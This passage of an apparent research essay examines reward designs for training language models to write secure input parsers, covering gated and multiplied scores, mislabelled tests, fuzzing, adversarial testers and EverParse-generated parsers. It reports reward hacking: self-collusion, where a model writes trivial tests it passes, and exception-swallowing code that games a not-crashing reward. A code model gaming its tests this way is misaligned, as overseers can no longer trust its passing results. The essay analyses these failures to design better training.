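Scoring only function selects the permissive program, and scoring only resistance selects the one that is useless to customers. The weighted sum has the same form as the reward in *SecureCodeRL*. Multiplying the scores uses the same idea as a metric in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that discounts security in nonworking code. The last rule, a gate, counts resistance only once the program does its job.

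All three combined rules choose the strict program, but early in training the model may not have written one yet. The rules then compare only the other two programs, and the weighted sum's choice depends on its weights. If resistance is weighted above about 0.53, the program that rejects nearly everything beats the permissive one, and training pushes the model toward refusing its customers. The product and the gate both avoid this.

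The gate gives a weak model nothing to learn from if all its programs score below 0.9 for function, because they all receive zero. Giving every program 0.1 × *F*, plus 0.9 × *R* if it passes the gate, would fix that. The three programs would then receive 0.28, 0.01 and 0.95. An all-or-nothing reward for passing every test would be worse than the gate, because all three would receive zero.

### How sloppy test data punishes the strict program

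These rewards depend on the functional tests correctly defining which inputs are valid. Suppose 12 of 100 functional tests require the program to accept malformed messages, perhaps because somebody copied the messages from old traffic that a lenient server had handled. The strict program passes 95% of the other 88 tests and fails these 12. Its function score falls to about 0.84, below the gate, so its reward is zero. The permissive program passes all 100 tests and earns 0.20, so it now beats the strict program. With these scores, the result reverses if slightly more than 5% of the tests are wrong in this way.

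Multiplying the scores is much more forgiving, since the strict program would still score about 0.79 against 0.20. But a program that stopped every attack and turned away half the honest customers would score 0.50. Multiplying is therefore safer while the test data is uncertain, and the gate is better once somebody has cleaned the data.

Something similar happened in *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024). A language model wrote format descriptions for 20 Internet protocols, which were tested on packets that Wireshark, a widely used program for inspecting network traffic, had labelled valid or invalid. For 11 of the protocols, no description passed the tests. Most of the disagreements arose because Wireshark was too lenient. The standard for RTP, which carries live audio and video, defines version 2, but Wireshark accepted packets with other version numbers, so the model's descriptions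 repeatedly failed because they required version 2. After two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, the model had at least one passing description for each of the 20 protocols. If the original tests had been used as a training reward, the model would have learned to stop checking the version.

### Where the attacks come from

A resistance score requires attacks to test against, and a model in training will learn to beat the ones it encounters. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured how far that success carries over to other kinds of attack. They split the tests for 31 Python tasks into a visible set and a hidden set, with different kinds of attack in each. For two of their three task collections, they kept a task only if a secure program passed every test and a deliberately flawed copy still worked but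 failed at least one attack. This is a good way to check that an attack test detects what it should.

Of the programs that passed every visible test, 5.6% to 18.8% failed a hidden one, depending on the method. The rate was highest when models saw the visible tests before writing code, although seeing them also raised success on the hidden tests by an average of 19.3 points. In one group of models shown the tests first, all 55 programs passed the visible tests and five failed the hidden ones. A reward based on the visible tests would have given those five full marks, and more rounds of the same tests would not have exposed them. With only 31 tasks, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant.

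Writing attack tests by hand is slow, so some systems have a model write them. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), a testing agent writes one functional and one security test before any code exists, which keeps it from fitting the tests to a particular program. In training, a model that writes both the code and the tests, and can see its own code, can cheat by writing trivial tests and passing them, which *Code-A1* (2026) calls self-collusion. Code-A1 therefore trains two models, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for exposing defects. The resulting coder matched or beat models trained on human-written tests, but this result was for ordinary programming, not security. *ATGen* (2025) uses a similar contest to train the tester, because a fixed set of bugs limits how much the tester can learn.

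Fuzzing takes less work because nobody has to write down the right answers. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes and other faults. In *Parsers*, a talk from the US defence research agency DARPA, Wallach (2025) recalls a university course in which second-year students wrote a JSON parser in Java. Fuzzing and similar tests helped them fix their bugs. A simple fuzz test even caught a fault in a well-known text-processing library. But a reward for not crashing is easy to game. A program can avoid crashing yet accept every input if it catches every exception and returns a default value, like the price lookup that returned 0 for an unknown currency. Combining the fuzzer with a grammar prevents this, because the program must then refuse any string outside the grammar.

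The most adaptable source of hostile input is an attacker that trains alongside the coding model. *Peer Pressure* trains a code reviewer rather than a code writer, and its attacker earns a reward only if a real exploit works. The reviewer's reward keeps rising even when its own attacker stops improving, so the researchers measure progress against attackers kept out of training. For a parser, the rule could be simpler. The attacker would score a point whenever the program accepted a string that the grammar excludes. A recogniser would decide this, so the attacker would have no language model to persuade. Using a language model as the judge also brings that model's limits into training. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) acknowledges that its results depend on how much its teacher model knows about security.

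A grammar can't be used to judge attacks on a whole application, such as redeeming one gift card twice. Testing these attacks requires a running server, with accounts and stored data that each attack may change. Patir and colleagues recommend rewarding function and security together, but warn that exploit tests for applications take a lot of resources and differ from one framework to another. Researchers will be tempted to train mostly on small parsers, where attacks take few resources to test, and the habit of assuming hostile input might then not carry over to larger programs.

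### The case against fighting fire with fire

Some researchers would not rely on the model's habits. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues against using one unreliable AI system to check or attack the output of another. Serious flaws tend to appear only after a long chain of unusual conditions, and a large program has too many possible paths to explore them all. Livshits writes that when an automated attacker finds nothing, "not found" often just means "not reached". If a flaw needs one particular input in ten million, 500 random tests have about a 0.005% chance of finding it. A real attacker can work on one target for months and use a model that did not exist when the defender ran the tests.

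This is a good argument against treating a passed attack test as proof of safety. It is a weaker argument against using attacks in training, where they only have to be common enough that checking input increases the reward. A model that learns to reject everything outside the grammar also blocks rare strings that were not in any test. But nobody can tell from the reward alone whether the model has learned that rule or only a list of attacks, so the finished code still needs some other assurance.

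Livshits proposes enforcing security while the model writes, with rules that it cannot break. For example, the model might have to put a bounds check before every array access and sanitise every string that goes into a web page. Such rules are hard to apply to a model that writes from left to right, because an unfinished program that has not yet sanitised its input may still do so later. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which generate all parts of the program together. The idea is more plausible because most security fixes are only a line or two long and affect one place.

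Livshits presents no experiment. Under the proposal, a rule can require a check before some operation, but to stop hostile input, somebody still has to specify which strings are valid. SafeCoder's UTF-8 check would have satisfied a rule that only required validation. Patir and colleagues note that existing methods for constraining a model's output cover only weaknesses that a rule about individual tokens can express.

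### Letting a generator write the parser

The LangSec remedy was to describe the format and generate the recogniser from it. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research and others, does this for binary formats, using a description language called 3D. A request with a version number and a report number might look like this:

```
typedef struct _REQUEST {
    UINT8 Version { Version == 2 };
    UINT16BE ReportNumber { ReportNumber <= 5000 };
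} REQUEST;
```

EverParse produces C code from such a description, along with a mathematical proof that the code never reads or writes outside its memory and accepts exactly the messages the description allows. The programmer doesn't write the bounds checks, so can't forget one.

The obstacle has been how much work the descriptions take to write. Microsoft uses EverParse in the core of Windows 11 and in other products, and one set of descriptions, about 5,000 lines long, took 18 months. Fakhoury and colleagues built 3DGen to reduce this work. GPT-4 reads a protocol's standard and writes a description in the 3D language, and a checker reports any errors in the code. A solver then generates some packets that the description accepts and some that it rejects, and Wireshark labels each one valid or invalid. GPT-4 revises the description until it matches the labels. *When AI Writes the World's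 Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) argues more generally that AI is making proof practical for everyday software.

A small formal language also makes the two-parser comparison much more powerful, because the solver can look for a packet that one description accepts and another rejects. If it proves that none exists in either direction, the two descriptions are equivalent for every possible packet. Eight protocols had more than one passing description, and for seven of them, at least two of those descriptions differed. For IPv4, one version restricted the values of a field, as the standard requires, and the other did not. Both had passed because no test packet broke that rule.

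Seven of the protocols also had descriptions written by EverParse's experts. Two matched the model's version exactly. In three others, the expert had made a mistake, such as omitting a constraint on a length field, and EverParse adopted the corrections. In the remaining two, TCP and IPv4, the model's version was too permissive even though it had passed its tests. When the researchers added tests generated from the expert's IPv4 description, the model produced a description equivalent to the expert's.

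The proof therefore covers the step from description to code but does not show that the description is right, so a generated parser can match its description and still accept input it should reject. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a verifier proves a specification that is valid but too weak to define what the program should do. Fakhoury and colleagues warn against using 3DGen to copy an old program's behaviour blindly. That warning is relevant to LangSec Workshop's *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI* (2025), which describes using AI to separate the parser from an existing program, generate a description that matches its behaviour, and replace the parser with EverParse's version. This removes memory errors but could leave the new parser as lenient as the original.

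Somebody has to read the descriptions, and Livshits doubts that developers will. People who let AI write their programs often accept every change it suggests, which makes them the least reliable part of any process that asks them to confirm a specification. 3DGen reduces the work by showing users example packets that one description accepts and another rejects. Deciding whether to accept a packet with the wrong version is easier than reviewing the logic. The grammar test would also help, because it applies to generated parsers as well as handwritten ones.

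Generated parsers also protect only the parts of a program that somebody chooses to generate. *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library whose core has been proved correct. A Claude agent ran 105 million fuzzing tests over a weekend and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a buffer overflow in the runtime for Lean, the library's language, and a denial-of-service flaw in the archive reader. Nobody had verified the archive reader, although strangers often send archives. A model that had learned to expect hostile input might have verified that part first.
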